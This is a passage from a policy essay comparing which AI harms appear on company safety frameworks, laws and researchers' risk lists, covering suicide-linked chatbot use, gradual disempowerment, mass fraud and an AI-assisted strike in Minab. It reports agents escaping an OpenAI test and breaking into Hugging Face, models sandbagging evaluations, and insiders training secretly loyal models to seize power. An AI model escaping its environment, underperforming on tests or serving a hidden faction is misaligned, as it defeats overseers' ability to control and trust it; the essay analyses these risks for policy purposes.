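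Rights groups also care about what happens after someone is harmed. Global Voices' *The digital crown* (2026), an essay from an international media network, calls for legal redress when an AI system violates a person's rights to life, equality, speech, essentials or privacy. Safety frameworks generally give people harmed by a model no way to claim compensation.

But rights groups also worry about lists that are too broad. CDT Europe worried that broad entries on persuasion and misinformation could lead companies to suppress legitimate speech, since every election campaign tries to persuade people.

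### Extinction, accidents and races

The best-known list from researchers concerned with extinction comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, brought together dangers that other people had described separately and sorted them into four categories:

- malicious use, in which people deliberately cause harm with AI
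- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or countries to use unsafe systems or give up control to them
- organisational risks, in which human error and complicated systems make a catastrophic accident more likely
- rogue AIs, which people struggle to control

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, malicious use includes propaganda and censorship as well as bioterrorism. The site's example of a race is an arms race that ends in automated warfare that no one can control.

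Company frameworks cover much of malicious use and rogue AI, but they don't list AI races or organisational failure as risk categories. One reason is that testers can check whether a model will help with a pathogen, but no test of a model will show that its developer is rushing. Still, these categories have proved relevant. Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for contractors for almost a year, and OpenAI failed to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face. Both were organisational failures at companies that already had detailed lists of dangerous capabilities.

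Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also advises xAI and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Those ties are relevant, although the list includes reckless competition between developers, which does not put the companies in a good light.

Another criticism from this side concerns dangers that nobody has thought of. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five company frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. The three wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for warning about extinction, but gave their own views. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where avoiding the mines you can detect is not enough. They want each company to estimate the total risk from its work, including risks it hasn't identified, and to stop if that total exceeds the expected benefits.

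Their main example is persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that an estimate showing the risk to be very low would justify leaving it out, but a lack of understanding does not. Their reasoning is right, but their demand for a number covering unknown dangers is harder to meet because nobody could check that number. A company could still use one as a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest expected load.

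Collman and colleagues want companies to take extreme persuasion more seriously, while CDT Europe fears what companies might do in the name of preventing it. A narrow category for models far more persuasive than any human might satisfy both, but a general "persuasion" category probably would not.

### Work, resources and power

A different tradition starts with how companies build AI and who owns it. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* quotes a proposal by Joana Varon, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Timnit Gebru. They want communities to control their data, developers to build small models for particular tasks, properly paid worker cooperatives to label data and moderate content, and less environmental damage. The proposal is more a programme for a different industry than a list of threats, but it implies that badly paid work, heavy use of resources, and control of AI by a few companies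 are harms.

Many of these harms happen before anyone uses the model, so testing the finished model would not reveal them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a review of published risk lists, describes companies exploiting refugees, prisoners and people on low incomes for this kind of work. It also describes the water that data centres need for cooling and the rare metals in the chips.

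Varon, Costanza-Chock and Gebru therefore disagree with the companies at an earlier point than CDT Europe does. In a frontier safety framework, a company takes for granted that it will build very large models and sets out the precautions they need. Someone who wants small models under local control would not accept that assumption, and adding an entry on wages or water to the framework would not settle the dispute.

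### A list designed for agreement

The Global Call for AI Red Lines tries to bring these groups together. Its launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. They include Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief; Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner; and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Paradigm Initiative, an African digital-rights organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.ai also signed.

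A red line is stricter than a company's capability threshold because it forbids something under any circumstances, but a company can often cross a threshold if it adds safeguards. The campaign gives examples of red lines without endorsing any exact wording. Some examples concern what people do with AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance or generating child sexual abuse material. Others concern the systems themselves, such as models that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can shut down.

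Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. Its website does not say who funds it. In six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries with officials, company researchers and civil-society groups. They report that the same six areas came up "independently" at each one: help with CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is useful evidence of common ground, but one campaign convened all six workshops, and many participants had presumably read the same earlier lists.

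The call warns of mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations", but neither is among the six areas. Mass surveillance is among the examples but not the six areas, and discrimination is in neither. The organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Seeking that agreement makes sense for a treaty, but it gives less weight to harms that some governments commit than to those that every government fears.

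Even with a list designed for agreement, governments appear not to have concluded the deal the campaign wanted by early December 2026.

### Seventy-four lists in one database

The AI Risk Repository, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the best overview of what such lists contain. In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for documents that classify the risks of AI. Adding citation searches and expert suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. They screened 7,945, using machine-learning software to judge when further screening was unlikely to find more relevant documents, and read 91 in full. Forty-three qualified, and experts later suggested 31 more that were added.

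The researchers copied the risks from these 74 documents, word for word where possible, producing 1,725 entries. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version in August 2024 had about 770. To sort the entries, the team revised an existing classification of language-model risks until it fit them. The revised version has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The original classification came from a paper led by a DeepMind researcher, so this survey of many groups' lists also started with categories from a company laboratory.

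The table compares the seven domains with the twelve company frameworks whose lists appeared earlier. A document can fall under several domains.

| Domain in the MIT repository | Share of documents | Share of risks | Closest entries in the twelve company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% | Loss of control or automated AI research, in 9 |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 77% | 19% | None |
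| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 16% | Weapons or cyberattack, in all 12; manipulation, in 3 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 14% | Discrimination, in 2; child sexual exploitation, in 1 |
| Privacy and security | 67% | 13% | Insecure code, in 1 |
| Human-computer interaction, such as overreliance | 52% | 7% | None |
| Misinformation | 47% | 5% | None |

The biggest gap is in social, economic and environmental harm, which about three quarters of the documents mention but no company lists. Short lists like the companies' are common, though. The average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains.

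In the repository, Slattery and colleagues found 6 subdomains in the Center for AI Safety's overview and 11 in a 2023 report by EPIC, an American privacy group. Four appear in both: disinformation and surveillance, cyberattack and weapons, concentration of power, and failures of governance. People worried about extinction and people worried about privacy therefore share more concerns than their campaigns might suggest. Concentration of power, one of the four, is not a category in any of the twelve company frameworks.

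### Why counting mentions doesn't rank the harms

The percentages show how many documents mention each risk, not how many authors independently judged it important. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, and a document that gives a risk one line counts the same as one based on years of work on it. Authors also borrow from one another. Two papers from 2021 and 2022 with the same lead author at DeepMind count separately, although they cover essentially the same 13 subdomains.

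The team also excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one kind of risk, place or industry. These rules would exclude a detailed investigation of police surveillance in one country, however good its evidence, but could admit a general paper that mentioned surveillance in passing. This probably puts local and Global South organisations at a disadvantage, because much of their work documents particular injuries to particular people.

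New dangers also take time to reach published lists. Only 7% of the documents mention risks from many AI systems interacting, though the team expects these risks to become more important.

Several of the same researchers surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 to compare the severity of risks directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or the analysis.

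The experts rated the harm they expected from each of the 24 risks over five years, on a scale from 1 to 5. Competition between developers or countries tied for the highest score, 3.49, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattack, though it appears in only 21% of the repository's documents. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents, more than any other risk, but was not in the top five.

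The exact order means little, because the top five scores ran only from 3.44 to 3.49. The probabilities also look high. The experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions. This is partly because a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. Experts also rated only risks in their own field, and they may well overestimate the dangers they study.

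Even with precautions, five risks still had an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattack, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Company frameworks cover the first two but have no category for the other three. The estimates are too rough to prove that the companies chose wrongly, but they make it harder to dismiss the omitted harms as obviously minor.

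### Does the risk lie in the model?

Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that most of these discussions start by treating risk as an objective property of a model, although somebody has chosen what to name, measure and fix. When the danger seems to lie in the model, a technical safeguard is the natural response, and developers are the natural people to provide it. Questions about whose rights a company violated, who is responsible and what the victims should receive get much less attention.

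Domino and Weedon use the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. In their view, early accounts concentrated on the model and neglected the human decisions that contributed to the incident. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI", although people at OpenAI had designed the test and set up the environment from which the models escaped. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet back in May. An independent investigation described several of the human decisions involved, even though it treated governance as outside its scope.

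A developer could reply that a framework for models can govern only what the developer controls. The developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, protect it from theft or delay its release, but can't make a bank hear an appeal from someone whose loan application the model rejected, or decide how much unemployment benefit a displaced clerk receives. Banks and parliaments make those decisions, so a developer that promised to solve these problems in its framework would be making promises on their behalf.

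The experts in the Delphi study partly support this reply. They assigned developers high responsibility for nearly all the risks, and governments and regulators a similar share. Saeri and colleagues point out that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard on the model can reduce several dangers at once. For the most severe harms, action by the businesses or people using the model may come too late. Focusing on the model is therefore often the most effective way to prevent harm, whatever its effect on the public debate.

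But the reply doesn't work for the Hugging Face incident, because developers control more than their models' behaviour. OpenAI controlled the test, the monitoring and the response to the warning in May. A framework could have specified who was responsible for each and what the company would owe an outsider it harmed.

The reply is much better for job losses and inequality. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, suggests that such problems may also need competition policy and labour protections, which a company can reasonably leave to governments. It is harder for a company to justify leaving out the pay of its own data workers or the water its data centres use, since it controls both more directly than it controls what a stranger does with a chatbot. The more likely reason for the omission is that these frameworks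 measure how capable a particular model is, and neither pay nor water use depends on that.

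## Which harms are left out, and by which rule

Companies leave some harms off their lists because the harms are too small. They leave off others that could be as large as a biological attack because of rules about how the harm happens, who causes it, or whether anyone can test for it. A harm can fail several of these rules at once, and the rule a company cites isn't always the one that matters most.

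### Many separate deaths

California counts deaths only if they come from a single incident, and OpenAI tracks a harm only if people feel it immediately or nobody can remedy it. Both rules tend to exclude harm that happens to one person at a time. Suicide linked to chatbots is a good example because OpenAI has published relevant figures.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users then, so this is about 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. About 560,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups. The number of users may have changed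 a lot since then, and OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable.

The figure of 1.2 million doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed or killed. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the people flagged. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is planning suicide, and the system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag about 0.15% of all users, and two in five of those flagged would not be planning suicide.

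Many of the others would have been suicidal without ChatGPT. The weekly figure of 1.2 million also doesn't show how ChatGPT replied or what each person did next. On more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's newest model met the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, because many of the same people probably come back.

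OpenAI's figures don't show how many people died who would have lived without ChatGPT, or how many people it helped to stay alive. A researcher would need the first number to count the deaths ChatGPT caused, and both to judge its overall effect.

The single-incident rule can exclude a large number of deaths if they happen one at a time, as an invented death rate shows. If bad replies led to one extra death a year for every 10,000 people in a stable group of 1.2 million, 120 people would die each year. That is more than twice California's threshold, but the law would cover none of these deaths because each would be a separate incident. If good replies saved 200 other people, ChatGPT would have saved lives overall, which would be a reason to keep it available but not a reason to ignore the 120 deaths.

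The argument for the rule, which also informs Anthropic's ranking of threats, is that people have time to notice and correct scattered harm. OpenAI's experience partly supports this. The company consulted more than 170 clinicians and estimates that its changes reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. It also began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

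However, the correction came only after very many people were using the product. By then one family had alleged that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life. Courts can hear such claims, and a separate California law, Senate Bill 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. So companies and legislators haven't neglected this harm. But although OpenAI tests its models' replies before release, its Preparedness Framework sets no failure rate at which it would hold a model back.

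### Small harms that weaken everything else

Leaving scattered harms to be corrected later makes less sense if they combine. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could end civilisation. In the "decisive" version, a single sudden event causes the collapse, such as a superintelligent system taking over. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it might once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

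Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which fake videos and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens almost everywhere. None of these harms is fatal by itself, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets collapse, and people who no longer trust any source of information turn on one another. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

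Most companies already list cyberattacks, so their frameworks might cover the final shock. But the same attack could do far less damage to a society with trusted news and stable employment, so a company that assesses it without considering the state of society could badly underestimate the harm. This part of Kasirzadeh's argument is useful even to someone who doubts that civilisation would collapse.

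Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This answers only part of the objection, because the pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that societies can't recover from them. The world did recover from COVID-19, partly thanks to the same connections.

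Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This is a reasonable plan for governments, but it would be hard to put in a company's framework. No developer can see the total harm, and Kasirzadeh does not try to say where the critical thresholds lie, so a developer could not tell whether its next model would push the total past one.

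### Losing influence without a final shock

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that needs no cyberattack and no AI that plans to take control. In its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions have always needed human work. For example, a state that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and fairly content.

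If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens, and each change that follows makes the next one easier. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't. The state taxes AI profits instead of wages and so depends less on its citizens. Companies spend some of their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change.

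Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in two ways. In the milder version, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. American workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so there is little experience of how institutions behave when they don't depend on human labour.

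California's single-incident rule clearly excludes such a process. OpenAI's rule excludes it less clearly, because the rule covers slow harm that nobody can remedy, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss would be effectively irreversible. But the process would probably not meet OpenAI's requirement for a measurable capability, because no test of one model can measure how much influence people have lost over their government.

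*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, objects that wages may disappear but somebody will still own the companies. If AI does what its owners want, they will collect the income and keep control. The result would be extreme inequality of power, which is terrible but would not disempower everyone. The owners would normally lose control too only if the AI were misaligned, and many frameworks already cover misalignment. The post's guess is that universal disempowerment by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme inequality of power or disempowerment by misaligned AI.

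One answer is that AI will mostly serve organisations, and a system that faithfully serves a company or ministry may not serve the people inside it. Competition could also push owners to hand over control that each would rather keep. But according to the post, only a few dozen people might control the leading companies and states. Truthful AI advisers could warn them where competition was leading, and a group that small could probably reach an agreement. That makes rule by a small elite more plausible than owners handing over control. The two outcomes may look much alike, though, to someone who owns no shares and has lost their job.

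The post also argues that people can respond as these problems appear, with better evidence than anyone has now and powerful AI to help. This is a strong reason to give sudden threats priority. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the process erodes the ability to respond. A parliament that could easily tax AI companies this year may not be able to once those companies provide most of the state's revenue. So waiting is sensible only if somebody is watching for the point at which it stops being safe.

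Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards disaster with almost no resistance. Their scenarios include many feedback loops that make things worse and none that slow the decline. In practice, people organise, and their resistance can redirect a technology. This is a fair criticism of any claim that decline is the default, but it isn't very reassuring, because Jedlička thinks the worst disruption could come from conflict over AI that people merely expect to arrive. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing make it fail by withdrawing their money.

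A list of catastrophic risks can include slow processes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to live. But it concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen "downstream", in how societies adopt AI and meet people's economic needs. Tax, welfare and competition policy are better tools for this than delaying one model. Developers can still supply data, as Anthropic does with its Economic Index, but nobody has said what reading on such an index should prompt a government to act.

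### Harm without a test

OpenAI tracks only abilities it can measure. In April 2025 it made autonomous replication a research category because the threat model was "not yet sufficiently mature".

This rule prevents false assurance. If a company promised to stop at a dangerous level of some ability but could not recognise that level, it could keep releasing models and truthfully say that none had crossed the line. But the rule also ties the list to past spending on research. Funders have less reason to pay for tests of a harm that no framework mentions, and without tests the harm stays off the next list.

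OpenAI's research categories are a sensible way out of this circle, because the company promises to work on the missing tests. It has an even better answer for "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use. If OpenAI can't overcome this, it will assume the model is more capable than it looks, using a "conservative upper bound" on its ability. A company could reasonably do this for a few dangers that would be bad enough, though it could never release anything if it did so for every conceivable danger.

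Self-replication is now partly covered under loss of control in OpenAI's document for regulators and in the EU Code. But OpenAI's tiers for it are exploratory and their meaning is uncertain, so they do not clearly commit the company to anything.

A harm can be measurable and still be left off the list. OpenAI can estimate how many users talk about suicide and how well its models reply, which is more than anyone can do for many listed dangers, so the measurement rule can't explain why suicide-related harm is missing.

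### Old harms made cheaper

Several frameworks exclude harms that people could already cause without advanced AI. Withholding a useful model from millions of people makes little sense if a criminal can get the same help from a search engine. The EU Code has a related but stricter test, which requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. This requirement is an obstacle to naming child sexual abuse material as a systemic risk.

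Calling a harm "already possible" can hide an enormous increase in its scale. For example, a gang with $10,000 to spend on fraudulent phone calls could make 10,000 calls with human callers at $1 a call. If one call in 1,000 succeeds and each victim loses $2,000, the gang takes $20,000 from ten people. With an AI voice at one cent a call, the same budget would pay for a million calls, and the same crime would take $2 million from 1,000 people, a hundred times as many victims.

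OpenAI's version of the rule takes scale and cost into account, so it would not exclude this fraud. The fraud would still stay off the list because its victims lose far less than hundreds of billions of dollars, and they lose it in 1,000 separate thefts. A critic who wants OpenAI to list fraud should therefore challenge its threshold for damage, since changing the "net new" test would make no difference.

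Criminal law covers both examples, and the EU has now banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Developers also close the accounts of fraudsters they detect. These measures work best when someone can find the offender or control the system, which is difficult if the offender is abroad and runs their own copy of an open model. They also mostly apply after the harm has happened. Few developers have promised to estimate, before releasing a model, how many more victims there would be if it made these crimes cheaper to commit.

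### Power seized from inside

OpenAI's 2025 framework describes separate safeguards for two of the main ways a model could cause severe harm. A malicious user could exploit the model, or the model could be misaligned and cause the harm itself. OpenAI mentions malicious people inside the company only when it discusses models at the Critical level. None of this deals directly with a chief executive or head of government who has the right to use a model that obeys perfectly.

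Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone seizing power illegally has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a small group would no longer need their consent. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about AI removing the need for people, but in a coup somebody exploits this deliberately and perhaps quickly.

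The report describes three ways this could happen. Political or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. People inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, then supply it to customers, including the armed forces. Or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them for strategy, hacking, weapons development and persuasion.

A secretly loyal model would be especially hard for existing frameworks to handle. Tests for hidden goals might well detect the loyalty, and Anthropic and others already run such tests to look for misalignment. But the results go to the company's leadership, which could include the person who planted the loyalty.

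Whether frameworks should already list the danger of an AI-enabled coup depends largely on how soon AI could replace enough people to make one possible, and on whether courts, rival companies and the armed forces would notice in time. Both are uncertain. A sceptic could also say that a policy which executives approve and can amend is a weak defence against those executives. Constitutions, boards and criminal law seem better suited to restraining them.

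That is a good argument about who should enforce the rule, but a company can still help outsiders enforce it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers audit their models for secret loyalties, forbid models from assisting a coup and give several parties access to their strongest systems. Sharing access makes it harder for a few employees to monopolise a powerful model, but it also makes the model easier for outsiders to steal.

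Anthropic's threat model for automated research already mentions shifts in the balance of power, and the EU Code's examples of possible systemic risks include concentration of power. Seizing power is also illegal almost everywhere, but laws against it are useful only if the attempt fails.

### Military use and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles struck a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, report at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and 95 wounded.

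The US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to plan its attacks. Maven combined satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield and generated options for strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Anthropic's Claude was embedded in the system, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

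AI's part in the strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article says retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working with outdated information. Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

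There is more agreement that the intelligence was old. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military missed the note and its systems did not share data. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

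These accounts are partly compatible. People can give software old data that leads it to recommend a school as a target, then approve the recommendation too readily because it came from software. Nobody outside the investigation can say how much the data and the approval each contributed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

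The strike killed about three times as many people as California's threshold requires, in a single incident, but the state's law excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Whether the strike was lawful is also disputed, since a UN mission reported grounds to believe it was a war crime. Even an unlawful strike would have to match one of the law's listed pathways. One of these is a model acting without meaningful human oversight, which probably would not apply if a person made the final decision. The EU AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

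Such exemptions have reasonable justifications beyond the limits on a state's power over federal agencies. An elected government, not a software company, should generally decide how a country fights, and publishing detailed tests of a targeting system could help an enemy. The armed forces must also obey the laws of war, which are in some ways stricter than any AI framework. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. That duty applies whether or not an attack involves AI, and however few people it kills.

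Enforcement is much weaker than the law itself, because the government that carried out the strike also controls the evidence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress had to demand the Pentagon's findings publicly. A government could keep military systems out of civilian AI law and still require a confidential report to legislators whenever a strike planned with AI kills many civilians.

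### Where the gaps remain

The table also includes discrimination, which the drafters of the EU Code moved off their main list.

| Harm | Main excluding rule | Other coverage | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide linked to chatbots | Single incident; immediate or irremediable harm | Company tests, lawsuits, California's law on companion chatbots | No failure rate at which OpenAI's framework would delay a model |
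| Social harms that combine to weaken society | Single incident; immediate or irremediable harm | Separate laws on privacy, employment and security | No developer can see the total, and nobody has set a critical threshold |
| Gradual disempowerment | Single incident; measurability | Tax, welfare, competition and labour policy | No agreed warning sign that would prompt governments to act |
| Autonomous replication | Measurability | Research at OpenAI; loss-of-control duties under the EU Code | Exploratory tiers make the company's promises uncertain |
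| Child sexual abuse material | Not specific to the most advanced models | Criminal law and the EU ban | Offenders can run open models privately |
| Mass fraud | Severity threshold; single incident | Criminal law, account closures, Meta's cyber category | Few developers estimate the extra victims before release |
| Discrimination | Not specific to the most advanced models | Equality law and the EU's rules for AI systems, some of them postponed | Firms that build on a model may be unable to remove its bias |
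| Power seized by a developer or government | Focus on malicious users and misaligned models | Criminal law, boards, constitutional checks, part of Anthropic's policy | Leaders control the tests, and the law may fail once they hold power |
| Civilian deaths in AI-assisted strikes | Exemptions for government or military activity | Laws of war, military investigations, legislative oversight | The government that carried out the strike controls the evidence |

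## Whose interests explain the lists

California's single-incident test excludes most of the slow harms that AI companies would find hardest to fix. The companies may have wanted that result, but legislators also had an ordinary reason to want a test that a court could apply. The exclusions alone therefore don't show why legislators chose the test.

At least five things could explain which harms end up on the lists. Companies may be protecting their profits, or security agencies may be setting the priorities. The people who write the lists may share the outlook of one research community, favour harms they can measure, or rank harms by the damage they expect. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

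Almost every list benefits somebody, so showing who benefits is not enough to explain why a list was chosen. AI companies benefit from listing biological weapons because it makes them look responsible, but their strongest opponents would probably list biological weapons too. To show that an interest caused a choice, a critic also needs evidence that people with that interest influenced the decision, and that the decision would have been different without their influence.

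### What companies have to gain

If commercial interest explains the lists, we would expect companies to leave out harms that come from ordinary, profitable use of their products and to prefer harms that are remote or cheap to prevent. Their omissions fit this prediction fairly well. None of the twelve frameworks covers job losses, although many customers pay for these products largely to replace human work. OpenAI's framework sets no limit on bad replies about suicide. Meta has dropped its instruction to stop development at the most serious risk level, which suits its commercial interests whether or not that was the reason.

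Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the harms that companies do list. OpenAI paused work over cyber risk and pays for extra monitoring, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from the public over hacking, a danger its policy doesn't list. A company that wanted only to make promises it could easily keep would have avoided making any about cyberattacks, because the skills that help a model attack software also help it write and repair software.

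Commercial interest also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, because the company gained little by doing so unless it expected a later model to reach the High threshold.

Someone who favours the commercial explanation can reply that these costs are small compared with the cost of a disaster involving the company's own model, and that visible restraint may prevent a stricter law. Both may be true. But if profit explains why companies list one expensive harm and also why they leave out another, the commercial explanation doesn't predict much.

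A narrower version of this explanation, that companies list everyday harms only when their customers want protection from them, fits the lists better. NVIDIA and Cohere, the two companies that list discrimination, sell mainly to other businesses, which can be sued for it. A clerk who loses a job to a model is usually not the customer. Two companies are not much evidence, but this version fits their lists and the absence of job loss from the other companies' lists.

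### How much influence companies have on governments

Companies write their own frameworks, so their influence on them is obvious. For laws and codes, the main question is whether companies influenced them. Social scientists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own benefit. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it.

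The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, most of them American, from government, research and civil society. At the time, none of the experts worked with a company that develops general-purpose models. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts identified each of the main channels of influence.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
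| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Status of company experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the channel most closely tied to the choice of harms. One interviewee described companies holding workshops for policymakers on which harms from AI are "salient". Another thought that the focus on generated text and images let companies avoid questions about policing, surveillance and war. Wei and colleagues also cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary practice that could set the agenda for regulation. Something similar later happened in California, which requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, and in the EU, where the drafters of the Code deliberately built on what companies already did.

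The interviews give little support to the popular accusation that large developers emphasize catastrophe to get strict rules that shut out smaller rivals. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, while most of the experts worried about rules that were too weak. One expert pointed out that a legal barrier hardly matters to a start-up that would already need a billion dollars to train a competing model.

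Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. The counts show how many interviews raised a channel but do not measure how far anyone's decisions changed. Wei and colleagues showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. They also did not choose the experts at random. The interviews predate SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code.

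Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Their results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people read each article independently. For 35 articles they initially agreed on no mechanisms, and they settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The study is therefore useful as a catalogue of tactics, but it doesn't show whether any of them changed a list of harms.

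### Following the money

The numbers on federal lobbying in the US are firmer because companies have to disclose what they spend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the American watchdog group POGO. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

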